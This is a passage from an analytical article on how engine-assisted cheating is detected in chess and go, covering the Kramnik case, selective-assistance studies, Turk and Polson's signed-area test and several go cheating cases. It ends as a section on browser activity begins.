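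The chance of such a run depends heavily on the opponents. Against players rated 400 points lower, the Elo formula predicts an average score of 91%, which could mean winning 88% of the games and drawing 6%. If the games are independent, the chance of scoring at least 45.5 out of 46 is then

0.88^46 + 46 × 0.88^45 × 0.06 ≈ 1.2%

Against opponents only 200 points weaker, with 70% wins and 12% draws, it falls to about one in 1.5 million.

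How unusual a streak is also depends on how many chances the player had to produce one. Someone who plays 20,000 games against opponents rated 400 points lower has more than 400 separate blocks of 46 games. About five of these blocks should reach a score of 45.5 by luck, and streaks can also start in the middle of a block. Seen alone, the best streak can look remarkable even if the player's whole record is ordinary.

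Shiva Maharaj, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov applied Bayes' rule to the streak and put the probability that Nakamura hadn't cheated at 99.6%. They accused Kramnik of the prosecutor's fallacy because he argued from how unlikely the streak was. They also rejected Nakamura's reply that Kramnik had cherry-picked the games. They argued that the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable the results are if the player cheated and if he didn't, not on why someone looked at them. That seems right if the analysis includes all of a player's games. If it includes only a streak that someone chose because it was extreme, the choice affects how probable the evidence was, and Nakamura has a point. The 99.6% figure also depends on the assumed prior odds of cheating. Odds ten times as high would reduce it to about 96%.

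FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked for a wider expert review, which the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission summarises in its decision. The experts were the economist and grandmaster David Smerdon, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, and Regan. They also relied on work by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal. They agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. Regan and Sonas found Rosenthal's analysis sound after considering Kramnik's criticisms of it. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks fitted ordinary statistical variation.

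Smerdon's comparison is the most useful of these for judging a streak, because it shows what the same search finds among similar players. If many of them have streaks that look as extreme, an extreme streak can't be a sign of cheating unless most of the elite cheats. Regan also examined the moves that Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky, another American grandmaster whom Kramnik had questioned, played in their Titled Tuesday games, and found no evidence of cheating. That test measures something different from streaks, since a player can win 45 games with moves no better than the model predicts.

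Kramnik replied that the experts had studied the wrong thing, because he looked for "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks. He also accused Smerdon and Rosenthal of flawed or fabricated research and Regan of bias. A streak in which a player scores far more than the ratings predict is stronger evidence than a string of wins over weak opponents. But an honest player who plays thousands of games will also overperform in some stretches, so Kramnik would still have to count how many stretches he searched. Regan and Sonas noted that he had never disclosed his methods in full.

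### The case against Kramnik

On 17 May 2024, Kramnik published a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays". Of the overperformers in Chess.com's study, 3.6% later lost their accounts for cheating in the event. A random sample of twelve overperformers would therefore include, on average, fewer than one such player. Kramnik used different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of how many innocent people could be on a list like this.

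Naroditsky died in October 2025 at 29. On 10 November, FIDE's management board filed a complaint about Kramnik's public statements, and the Fair Play Commission added its own in December. Kramnik denied accusing anybody. He said he had published accurate statistics and asked for investigations, that "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the event as a whole, and that he wasn't responsible for how others read his posts. He also said FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to let them review his data.

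A three-member chamber decided the case on 3 July 2026. All three members found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to act as a role model. A two-to-one majority also found him guilty of psychological abuse, violating players' dignity, making unjustified and reckless accusations of cheating, and failing to cooperate with the investigation. The chamber banned him from FIDE competitions and most official roles in chess for two years, suspended the second year on probation, and ordered twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000.

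The chamber did not find Kramnik's method wrong, because it accepted that the experts couldn't definitively prove the method unreliable while parts of it remained undisclosed. It also held that a reliable method wouldn't have excused his conduct. The majority on the accusation charges objected that he had publicly linked named players to cheating using a method nobody had validated, when he could have used FIDE's confidential complaints procedure.

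The chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed on those charges. He argued that publishing statistics isn't the same as making an accusation, and that Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion, including remarks by other elite players about cheating in Titled Tuesday. He also thought it inconsistent to condemn Kramnik for using an unverified system when the expert report hadn't been able to refute that system. The majority's position is easier to defend if the burden of proof lies with the accuser. Someone who accuses a player should be able to show that the method works, and a method that others can't check gives them no reason to believe the accusation. But the majority also relied on the experts' criticisms of the method, and Arfa's objection is somewhat persuasive on that point.

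The chamber's findings about harm were narrow. It found that at least one person had suffered significant distress, including panic attacks and withdrawal from competition, but didn't name the person. The description resembles the account of David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, who had told FIDE that the accusations caused panic attacks, trouble sleeping and concentrating, and acute suicidal thoughts in June 2024. Kramnik denied responsibility and said that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress.

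Three of Naroditsky's friends had described how deeply the accusations affected him. The chamber made no specific finding that Kramnik had harmed Naroditsky, and none about the cause of his death. The Fair Play Commission had mentioned the death only as context, without suggesting that Kramnik caused it. The chamber cleared Kramnik of a separate charge of causing reputational harm because it thought the injured players themselves would have had to bring that claim.

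Kramnik appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations, according to Алешин's *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (2026). He also took the case to CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026 (РИА Новости, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026). In September he said he had sued FIDE in a Lausanne court for about $675,000 in damages.

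## Cheating on only a few moves

Selective assistance is the use of an engine on only a few chosen moves. A strong player may need very little help, as a famous honest game shows. At Las Palmas in 1996, Garry Kasparov spent a long time on his 20th move against Viswanathan Anand, looking at a pawn push that he couldn't make work. The game ended in a draw, and his helpers told him afterwards that the push would have won, so one signal from the audience would have been enough. In a letter printed with *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess* (McClain, 2012), Kenneth Regan called this kind of help the major problem to come and conceded that help on a single move "won't show up" in his analyses.

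### What one or two moves are worth

Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, measured the effect of such help in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*. He had Stockfish play against itself with both sides limited to a rating of 1500, somewhat past beginner level. In each game, a helper at Stockfish's maximum setting, 3190, could replace a fixed number of White's moves with its own. He ran a million games for each setting, so the standard error of each average is less than 0.001. The last column below converts the scores into rating points with the Elo formula.

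| Help for White | Average score | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| One random move | 0.512 | none |
| Five random moves | 0.585 | about 50 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 | about 140 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 | about 255 |

Without help, White scores slightly more than half because it moves first. One engine move at a random point gains nothing, but one well-timed move gains almost three times as much as five random ones. Using a simpler method to time the engine moves, White scored 0.838 with three and 0.907 with four. When allowed three, White used all of them in only 44% of games, partly because it was often already winning.

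These results are for weakened engines, and people would probably gain less. Stockfish plays at 1500 by picking inferior moves partly at random, which isn't how people make mistakes. It is also better than people at winning from a good position. Keren compared its games with Lichess games between people rated 1500 to 1520. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine scored 0.81 and the people 0.64. The gap averaged 0.08 over all the positions he compared, so he subtracted that from the engine's score with one well-timed move and estimated that a person would score about 0.63. That would still be equivalent to gaining about 85 rating points.

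Even 0.63 may be too high, because the gap between engines and people grows with the size of the advantage, and a well-timed engine move presumably tends to create a large advantage. The study also tested only one level of play. Masters make fewer mistakes for a helper to prevent, but they are more likely to win once they are ahead, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### A tournament with assigned cheats

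David Smerdon, one of the experts who reviewed the accusations against Nakamura, has tested selective assistance on human players. His co-researcher von Hippel describes the design in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*. Eight players rated from 1700 to 2300 played each other twice online without knowing who their opponents were, for 56 games in total. Before a game, the researchers told some players that they would be cheats in that round. The researchers then sent them engine suggestions at moments the researchers judged critical, and the players were free to ignore these suggestions.

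After the tournament, players could accuse their opponents of cheating. They gained a point for a correct accusation and lost a point for a false one, while a cheater caught by an opponent lost 1.5 points. Prize money depended on the final total, so players had a financial incentive to cheat without being noticed and to catch others who cheated.

The players performed better in the games where they cheated, according to the chess-course site Chessable, which supported the research. The improvement came only from the engine's moves. Pinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that the cheats played worse than usual on the moves they chose themselves. Smerdon thinks they were distracted and felt a bit guilty. Keren's simulation leaves out this decline, which is another reason to expect people to gain less from cheating than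 the simulated players do. Smerdon accepts that cheats may get better with practice, and eight players are too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

The accusations were correct 69% of the time. The number of engine moves a cheat played did not affect how suspicious the opponent was. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the other player had cheated. Smerdon suspects that people shift the blame for their own bad play. If he is right, an opponent's complaint is poor support for a borderline z-score, because the complaint partly reflects how badly the opponent played.

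Smerdon and von Hippel then showed the games to chess players around the world, seven games each. Participants saw approximate ratings, a graph of the engine's evaluations and the time spent on every move, and they could run their own engines. They answered correctly about 54% of the time, and those with more than ten years' experience did so 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's strongest players, got three of his seven right. The leaderboard listed 45 people with perfect scores, but if the 6,769 participants in Smerdon's later count had tossed coins, about 53 would have had perfect scores.

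### Why totals miss a few moves

Statistical tests have trouble with the same games because a few extra engine moves are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between tournaments. Take the 2100-rated player from the earlier example, who is expected to match the engine on 100 of 200 relevant moves over nine games, with a standard deviation of 6.6. Suppose the player takes one engine move per game, in ordinary positions where they would have matched the engine 40% of the time anyway. Each assisted move adds 0.6 of a match on average, so the nine moves add 5.4 matches and raise the z-score by 0.8. Two moves per game raise it by 1.6, well short of the 2.50 that FIDE accepts as supporting evidence.

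Regan's test of average error may be more sensitive to well-timed help, which prevents large mistakes. But an honest player having a good week can also avoid one blunder per game. In *Littlewood's Law*, Regan acknowledges the criticism that his method misses help on a few critical moves, and accepts that a case goes no further when the score is not statistically significant.

More games make the excess easier to detect, because it grows in proportion to the number of games while the standard deviation grows only with the square root. Over nine such tournaments, two assisted moves per game would produce a z-score of about 4.9, before Regan's correction for dependence between moves. But a long record also magnifies the effect of any error in the player's rating. The match rate alone can't distinguish a player who gets help on one move per game from an honest player whose rating is 180 points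 too low, because both would be expected to exceed the predicted rate by 2.7 percentage points.

Totals also leave out which positions the matches occurred in. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of matching the engine in each of two easy positions and a 30% chance in each of two hard ones. The expected number of matches is 2.4. An honest player might match in both easy positions and miss both hard ones. A cheat might match in both hard positions and deliberately play something else in the easy ones. Both players have two matches, and therefore the same z-score of −0.5.

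Christian Turk and Nicholas Polson prove in *Chess Signatures of Play* that shuffling the centipawn losses and engine matches among the positions doesn't change the average loss, the match rate or Regan's z-score. The z-score stays the same because the expected number of matches depends only on the positions, which haven't changed, and the actual number is a total, which is the same in any order. Turk and Polson conclude that a cheat who takes help in hard positions can escape any test that uses only totals by playing just badly enough elsewhere.

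The proof is correct, but it applies to an unusual kind of cheat. To keep the totals exactly the same, a player has to play worse on purpose in easy positions, which loses part of the advantage. A player who takes help twice and otherwise plays normally changes the totals, but too little to notice.

The weakness also comes from the adding up, not from Regan's probabilities. In the example with four positions, those probabilities give the honest pattern a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 40%, and the cheat's pattern 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09%. A test that compared the likelihood of the two patterns would detect the difference immediately. It would need accurate estimates of each position's difficulty, and Regan listed better measurement of difficulty as a near-term task in his 2024 talk.

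### A game as a path

Turk and Polson's own solution is to keep the order of the moves. For each of the player's turns, they record the complexity of the position, such as how widely the engine's values for the top moves are spread, and the quality of the move, which is the centipawn loss with a minus sign. Each turn becomes a point on a graph, with complexity on one axis and quality on the other. Joining the points in order gives a path, and the signed area measures how much the path circles in one direction:

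signed area = ½ × Σ (c_t−1 × q_t − c_t × q_t−1)

where c_t is the complexity on turn t and q_t is the quality of the move.

Suppose a game has three turns and only the middle position is hard, so the complexities are 0, 1 and 0. One move has a quality of 1, and the other two have a quality of 0. The signed area is +0.5 if the good move comes on turn 3, just after the hard position, and −0.5 if it comes on turn 1. The average quality is the same in both cases.

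In Turk and Polson's model, an honest player's moves get worse on the same turn that the position gets harder, and the signed area between complexity and quality averages about zero. A cheat's good moves come one turn after the hard positions, so the area is positive. The full method adds the turn number and a running count of engine matches, and computes a signed area for each of the six pairs of measurements. In the simulations, however, almost all of the signal comes from the area between complexity and quality.

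This is a problem because a player who gets help in a hard position plays the engine's move in that position, not on the next turn. In the example, the good move would come on turn 2, and the signed area would be exactly zero. The signed area is also zero for a whole game in which quality rises and falls in step with complexity, because the two products in each bracket cancel. Turk and Polson call the delay the "engine-consultation lag", but they don't explain why a cheat would need help in one position and receive it in the next. A plain correlation between complexity and quality on the same turn would be a more direct test.

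The other five areas may partly make up for this. In one simulation, Turk and Polson took honest games with the accuracy of Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, and rearranged the moves so that, in their description, the best ones landed on the hardest positions. The six areas together ranked a rearranged game as more suspicious than an honest one about 75% of the time. Regan's z-score did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

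### Checking the score after every game

One game says little, so Turk and Polson combine games in the running score described earlier. They start with a collection of honest games and measure how far the six areas of a new game are from the usual values. The p-value of the new game is the share of honest games that are at least as unusual. A formula then turns the p-value into a multiplier:

multiplier = (1 − p + p × ln p) / (p × (ln p)²)

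An ordinary game with p = 0.5 gives 0.64, and an unusual one with p = 0.01 gives 4.45. In the simulations, the organiser flags a player whose running score reaches 100.

These are six of the first ten games of a simulated match by a heavily assisted player:

| Game | p-value | Multiplier | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.88 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
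| 4 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 45.25 |
| 9 | 0.270 | 0.81 | 9.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 17.75 | 172.64 |

After game 2, the score is 2.53 × 0.88, or about 2.2. Game 4 multiplies the score by almost 18, bringing it to 45, and the next five games, all unremarkable, reduce it to below 10. Game 10 raises it above 100. Games 4 and 10 have the same multiplier, even though game 10 was considerably more unusual, because the reference contained 800 honest games, too few to show that a result is rarer than about 1 in 800.

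The running score works like the money of a gambler who bets that the player is cheating. If the player is honest, the bets are at best fair, so a gambler who starts with 1 will have at most 1 on average, whenever they decide to stop. Suppose they stop as soon as they have 100. If that happened more than 1% of the time, those occasions alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. An honest player's score therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the organiser checks it.

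The 1% limit applies to each player separately. A federation that monitored 1,000 honest players could still expect to flag up to ten of them, so it would need a threshold well above 100. An investigator who runs the test with several engines can average the running scores and keep the 1% limit, but choosing the highest score can break it.

The faster the score grows, the sooner a player is flagged. With heavy assistance, the score grew by a typical factor of 1.37 per game, which predicts a flag after about 15 games. The median in the simulation was 14 games. For honest players, the score shrank by about a quarter per game, and none of the 400 honest matches was flagged.

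### How much help the test can detect

Turk and Polson also varied the number of assisted moves in simulated games where the player had 40 turns. The table shows the share of cheating players the test flagged within 40 games.

| Assisted moves per game | Cheats flagged within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Keren's cheat gains 140 rating points from one move and 255 from two, and this test has almost no power at either level. A player would have to use 12 assisted moves per game to be caught, and would by then have gained most of what an engine can offer. Turk and Polson acknowledge this and warn that calling an unflagged player innocent would be a serious misuse of the method.

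They recommend using the signed areas alongside the totals. The next table gives the chance that each test ranks a randomly chosen cheated game above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Simulated cheat | Totals | Signed areas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
| Same totals, with the best moves rearranged | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

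The combined test loses very little detection performance against either cheat, which is a good argument for using it. But both cheats change the pattern of a whole game, so these figures don't apply to someone who takes help on only two moves. The 0.949 figure also depends on the details of the simulation, since the rearranged Carlsen-level games gave only 0.75.

### What real games might change

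All of these results come from artificial players. Turk and Polson wrote the equation that makes a cheat's good moves follow hard positions, then showed that their test can detect that pattern. They also simulated an honest player with Nakamura's accuracy and varied style, and the test never flagged this player in 400 runs of 46 games. We can learn little about Nakamura from this, because the simulated honest players had no tendency to play better after hard positions.

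Real honest players might also show such a pattern. Someone who calculates a long combination does the difficult work at the start, and the next few moves may be easy because they were already planned. If the player's earlier games show the same pattern, comparing against those games allows for it. If they don't, perhaps because the player has since switched to sharper openings, an honest change of style could look like cheating.

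The guarantee also requires the multiplier to average no more than 1 whatever happened in the previous games. Tiredness or a bad loss could break this condition. In *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis*, Gee, Seese and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in Lichess games, most lasting two minutes or less. They estimated how much more likely a player was to win after a win than after a loss. The average effect was close to zero at every level they studied. Estimates for individual club players and grandmasters ranged from −10 to +12 percentage points, although most were near zero.

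The assumption seems to hold on average, but an organiser who flags a player needs it to hold for that player. Gee and colleagues also measured wins, not the quality of moves. A player could win just as often after a loss and still play differently, for example by choosing more complicated positions. Turk and Polson suggest a version of the running score that accounts for earlier games, but they haven't built it.

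The collection of honest games is probably the hardest part to get right. With 800 games, the most unusual 1% began at a distance of 21.0 from the average. With only 100 games, they began at 18.3, so a small collection makes ordinary games look rarer than they are. Few tournament players have 800 recent games at the same speed, and a fast-improving junior was a weaker player in older games. The earlier games may also not have been honest. If someone had taken help on the same number of moves for years, the collection would be full of assisted games, and the next one wouldn't look unusual.

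## Detection in go

Agreement with an engine's top move is harder to interpret in go than in chess, because a go position often has several moves of nearly equal value. In the extreme case of the first move, the four corner star points are exactly equal by symmetry, but only the one the engine happens to list first counts as a match. Exact ties become rarer as the board fills up, but near-ties remain common while large areas are open.

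As in chess, the engine's first choice also depends on how long it searches. A modern go engine has a neural network that proposes moves and a search that plays out the promising ones and may change their order. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) compared the network's first choice with the search's in KataGo, using four versions of the network on four complete games. The two agreed in only 53% to 64% of positions. Two investigators using the same program could therefore get quite different match counts if one let it run longer.

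### Points and winning chances

Go investigators mostly use three measures. One is the top-choice match, counted as in chess. Another is looser and accepts any of the engine's top three moves.

Point loss is the go counterpart of centipawn loss. If KataGo's predicted winning margin for Black falls from 3.0 points to 2.2 after Black moves, the move lost 0.8 points.

A similar measure is the change in winning chance. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, define the Human-AI Gap as the player's winning chance after the engine's move minus the winning chance after the move actually played. If those are 62% and 58.5%, the gap is 3.5 percentage points, about the average for the Korean professionals they studied.

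Changes in winning chance can misrepresent the size of a player's mistakes. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that a one-point error might lower the winning chance by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end. In a game where Black starts with a large handicap, Black can lose points steadily while the winning chance stays above 90%, until one last small error, no worse than the others, makes White the favourite. The early open-source engines reported only winning chances. KataGo also estimates the score, which is partly why *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, recommends it for analysing human play.

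Average point loss has problems too. It varies with the type of game and can miss a cheat who is already winning. Many engines choose moves by winning chance alone, so once their chance reaches about 98%, they start to play moves that lose points. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen treat a sudden drop in efficiency at that stage as a sign of an engine. This seems a weak sign by itself, because people with a big lead also play safe.

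They illustrate their method with four online games that a professional had reviewed. In the one they judged honest, both players lost about 0.65 points per move. In another, the players lost only 0.25 and 0.20, a level they thought even the world champion would find difficult to reach. In a third, Black lost 0.16 per move up to move 61 and by then had a 98% chance of beating a professional. Black had also played several moves that few people would consider, all of them KataGo's first choices.

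Nobody confessed to cheating in these games, so they can't be used to measure how often the method is wrong. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen did use their tools in a real online tournament to catch a player who then admitted cheating. They still doubt that automatic detection will ever be feasible, because of the danger of false positives.

### The 98% game

The best-known dispute over go statistics began in November 2017, in the Pandanet Go European Team Championship, an online league. Carlo Metta of Italy beat Reem Ben David of Israel, and the Israeli team protested. Both players were 4 dan, a strong amateur rank, in a league whose best players were 6 or 7 dan or professionals.

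Jonas Egeberg, who managed the league's top division, compared Metta's moves with those of Leela 0.11, a free engine roughly as strong as the best European players. *Decision* (2018), a thread on the go forum Life in 19x19, quotes his explanation. He looked at moves 50 to 150 and counted a move as similar if it was among Leela's top three choices and its winning chance was within 5 percentage points of the first choice's. Metta scored 70–80% in several recent in-person games and 98% (49 of Metta's 50 moves in that range) in the game against Ben David. The other move was Leela's fourth choice, less than one percentage point behind its first.

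On 25 March 2018, the referee ruled that Metta had used Leela. Pandanet's *Decision* (2018) declared all his games that season forfeit and banned him from that season and the next.

The chance of an honest player getting at least 49 matches out of 50 depends heavily on the assumed match rate. If each move has a 70% chance of matching, a player will do this about once in 2.5 million games. At 80%, the figure is about once in 5,200 games, and at 89%, about once in 47. Forum members made similar calculations. The 89% came from a short stretch of a league game by another player, so it isn't a reliable average. But if it were the true rate, one such score would have been unremarkable in the 60 games the league had played in its first three rounds.

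All three figures assume the moves are independent and equally difficult. Bill Spight, one of Egeberg's main critics on the forum, pointed out that weaker players would also have found four of Metta's moves in one corner.

### What other games looked like

Egeberg's explanation gave no figures for other players. A British 4 dan who posts as Uberdude collected some by running Leela 0.11 on moves 50 to 149 of twelve games, including two of Metta's other wins in the league. Spight and Uberdude (2018) discuss the results in *Decision*.

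| Player | Opponent | In Leela's top three | Leela's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metta (4 dan) | Ben David | 98% | 72% |
| Ben David (4 dan) | Metta | 80% | 54% |
| Metta (4 dan) | Kulkov | 86% | 62% |
| Kulkov (6 dan) | Metta | 80% | 68% |
| Metta (4 dan) | Bajenaru | 78% | 60% |
| Bajenaru (6 dan) | Metta | 74% | 50% |
| Players in the other nine games | – | 54–88% | 34–64% |

The 98% is clearly unusual, since the other 23 scores average about 73% and the highest is 88%. But Metta's lead almost disappears when only Leela's first choice counts. He then scores 72%, and Kulkov, who lost to him in a different game, scores 68%. Metta played 36 first choices, 13 second or third choices and one fourth choice. An honest player in good form might produce that mixture, and so might a cheat who varied the moves to avoid attention or ran Leela for a different length of time.

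Metta's other wins also fit poorly with the accusation. In *Decision*, Uberdude argued that if 98% showed cheating and ordinary scores showed honest play, Metta would have beaten two 6 dans without help and then used Leela against a 4 dan. Metta's results for the season were about 250 rating points better than his official rating. Uberdude found that he himself had a comparable run in an earlier season and that a teammate had one in the same season as Metta's, though over fewer games.

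Uberdude picked the games for these comparisons informally, some because he expected a player to resemble Leela or to differ from it, and 24 scores are too few to show whether a score of 98% occurs once in a hundred games or once in ten thousand. The scores also depend on the search. In one position, Leela ranked the move played third, 3.7 percentage points behind its top choice, so the move counted as a match, but a gap 1.3 points larger would have made it a mismatch. When Uberdude placed the stone on the board, let Leela analyse the new position and then returned to the original one, Leela rated the same move best.

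Spight and Uberdude also objected that the game had come under investigation because it resembled Leela's play, so the resemblance couldn't count as new evidence. Spight wanted evidence from at least ten games, and he wanted to know instead whether Metta played better in the suspect games than he normally did without help.

### The appeal

The league's appeals commission reversed the decision on 18 May 2018. In Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, the commission accepted that Metta's results had been exceptional enough to explain the suspicion, and that the league manager had acted in good faith. But it found weaknesses in the analysis and held that nobody had proved a breach beyond reasonable doubt. It considered such proof "hard if not impossible" for internet games with the tools available, and suggested that organisers record players on camera.

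The commission didn't say whether it thought Metta had cheated. One strong player complained on the forum that most top players were angry about the reversal. In a later part of *Decision*, Uberdude replied that people were now citing evidence the original announcement hadn't used, including Metta's rating history and strong players' opinions of his moves. Uberdude thought this evidence deserved attention but disagreed with the critic's view that Metta had dominated Bajenaru. He thought Bajenaru had played a terrible opening and that a 4 dan could find Metta's moves on a good day.

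### Kim Eun-ji's confession

Kim Eun-ji was 13 and the youngest professional in Korea when she beat Lee Yeong-ku, then ranked seventh in the country, in an online tournament on 29 September 2020. *Go player cheated using AI* (Park, 2020) reports that Lee raised the suspicion that she had used AI. *'Genius Baduk Girl' Kim Eun-ji Suspended for 1 Year for Cheating* (Lim) adds that her moves closely matched an engine's recommendations and that the Korea Baduk Association and the national team asked AI experts to analyse the games. Kim then admitted using AI help. On 20 November, the association banned her for one year, taking into account her age, confession and remorse.

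Kim's play was investigated because it resembled an engine's, and her confession settled the case. The game is therefore a rare chance to test a detection method on a confirmed instance of cheating. Shin and colleagues compared her first 50 moves with the openings of the 51 other games in her professional career. Her average gap from the engine was 1.02 percentage points in the assisted game and 2.35 in the others.

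The difference was highly significant, but the test compared the two averages, and an investigator would need to know how often one of Kim's honest games would look this good. Her moves in the other games had a standard deviation of 4.30, so an average over 50 of them should have a standard deviation of about 0.6 if the moves are independent. The assisted game was therefore about 2.2 standard deviations better than usual, which is below even the lower threshold of 2.50 that FIDE uses for supporting evidence in chess. On a bell curve, honest play would reach that level about once in 70 games.

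The spread of her mistakes may be more informative. Her median gap fell only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.60, but the variance fell from 18.51 to 4.53. Most of the improvement came from avoiding large errors, so an investigator who looked only at typical moves would have missed it.

### Hidden phones and cameras

Physical evidence decided the case of Qin Siyue, a Chinese professional. Referees caught her with a phone and an AI program during a routine check on 15 December 2024, in the ninth round of the women's event at the Chinese team championship. Match footage and witnesses confirmed that she had hidden the phone in the venue that morning, according to Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating* (2025). The Chinese Weiqi Association announced an eight-year ban on 26 February 2025. It also revoked her professional rank and cancelled her results, as Sixth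 Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025) reports.

A Korean criminal case also involved a device. At a qualifying tournament for professionals in January 2020, a player filmed the board with a hidden camera while an accomplice in a nearby internet café entered the moves into a go program. A court sentenced the player to one year in prison with two years' probation, plus community service, according to Lee's *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment*.

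Players who make accusations without such evidence can be punished themselves. After Li Xuanhao beat Shin Jin-seo in a world championship semifinal in December 2022, Li's national teammate Yang Dingxin hinted on social media that Li had used AI. Global Times reports that the Chinese association investigated, found no evidence of cheating and banned Yang from most competitions for six months.

### Honest players who learn from engines

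An investigator who compares a player with honest games from the past has to allow for what players have learned since. Shin and colleagues measured this change in 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The gap between the professionals and the engine hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, when players could see its moves but not its evaluations of the alternatives. The gap fell markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero and similar programs let players analyse any position. Professionals who couldn't use the programs because of military service showed no such improvement.

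Almost all of the gain came in the first 50 moves, where players can copy lines they have studied. Moves 51 to 140 showed no visible improvement. *how go players disempower themselves to ai* (Ashe, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate analysis of professional games, with all the improvement before move 60. Ashe, a go teacher, thinks players have memorised the engine's openings without understanding them well enough to play better afterwards. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if openings were easier to learn from an engine than middle-game fighting.

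A larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), covers 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It found that players made significantly better decisions after superhuman engines arrived. Previously unplayed moves also became more common and became associated with better play. A strong, original opening move is therefore much weaker evidence of cheating than it would have been in 2015.

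A test that used professional openings from before October 2017 as its honest baseline could flag preparation as cheating. The middle game gives a steadier baseline, so it is reasonable to start at move 50, as Egeberg did. But these studies measured the quality of moves, not their resemblance to a particular engine's. Someone who trains with Leela for two years, as forum members said Metta had, might choose Leela's moves more often without playing any better. Recent supervised games by the same player would help to distinguish the effects of training from cheating, if the player was studying with the same engine when those games were played.

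### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Penalties for professionals have become harsher. Kim was banned for a year. In March 2022, the Chinese association gave Liu Ruizhi a one-year ban for using AI in an online qualifier. Global Times reports that his supervisors at the qualifier had failed to do their job. Qin was banned for eight years. After Kim's case, the Korean association introduced three-year suspensions and permanent bans, and allowed itself to suspend a player for 30 days in an emergency.

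Ashe reported in 2026 that go organisations rarely punish cheating in ordinary online play, whereas chess sites detect it automatically and act on it. Ashe taught at an online school whose league had no ratings or prizes, and estimates that about half the students had used AI in at least one game and one in ten did so habitually. These estimates are based partly on confessions and partly on Ashe's judgement of the moves, so they can't serve as a base rate for other places. Still, they suggest that casual players cheat even when there is little to gain.

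Some of the students chose only moves that lost no more than a set number of points according to their engine. This would keep their rate of matching the engine's top choice low, especially in positions with many good moves, and their average point loss could look human. But it would also remove the large mistakes that people normally make, so the spread of the losses might be more useful for detection than the average, as in Kim's game.

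Ashe also saw very little cheating in important online tournaments that put players on camera, even though a determined cheat could easily have evaded the cameras. Nobody measured the effect, and cheats who did evade them may have gone unnoticed. The appeals commission recommended cameras in 2018, after deciding that the moves alone couldn't prove the case against Metta.

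## Timing, browser activity and supervised play

Besides the moves, chess sites record how long a player takes over each one, whether the game window is in front, how old the account is and which opponents have complained about it. These records matter most when the moves alone are inconclusive, as they are when a strong player takes help only once or twice a game. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* describes automatic bans based on a combination of more than 100 gameplay factors. Chess.com keeps the details secret so that cheats can't use them to avoid detection. Natesh Pillai, a Harvard statistician, vetted the algorithms in 2016, but there are no public figures for how often each signal is wrong.

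### Time per move

An engine can produce a good move in about a second in almost any position, so someone who copies it may take about the same time over every move. Players working without an engine recapture a piece almost at once and slow down when they have a real choice. The table shows six moves by each of two invented players in a fast game, with the difficulty of each position rated from 1 to 5.

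| Difficulty | Honest player | Player copying an engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 4 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 5 | 25 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |

Both players average eight seconds a move, but the correlation between time and difficulty distinguishes them. It is 0.97 for the honest player and 0.30 for the other. A real case would need far more than six moves, and a measure of difficulty for people, which isn't the same as difficulty for an engine.

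Honest players can also break the pattern of spending longer on harder moves. Someone who knows an opening by heart will play 15 difficult moves in a few seconds each, and a player who has spent a minute calculating a combination may play the next four moves instantly. A slow connection adds a few seconds to easy and hard moves alike. In one-minute games, almost everyone moves at a steady pace because they have no time to vary it.

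A cheat with some acting ability can also fake the delays. Maxim Dlugy, a grandmaster, once watched a player he suspected of cheating spend ten seconds on a move that Dlugy thought deserved five to ten minutes. He added, in remarks quoted in Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report* (2022), that a 2600-rated player with the same device would know exactly when to stop and think.

### Leaving the game window

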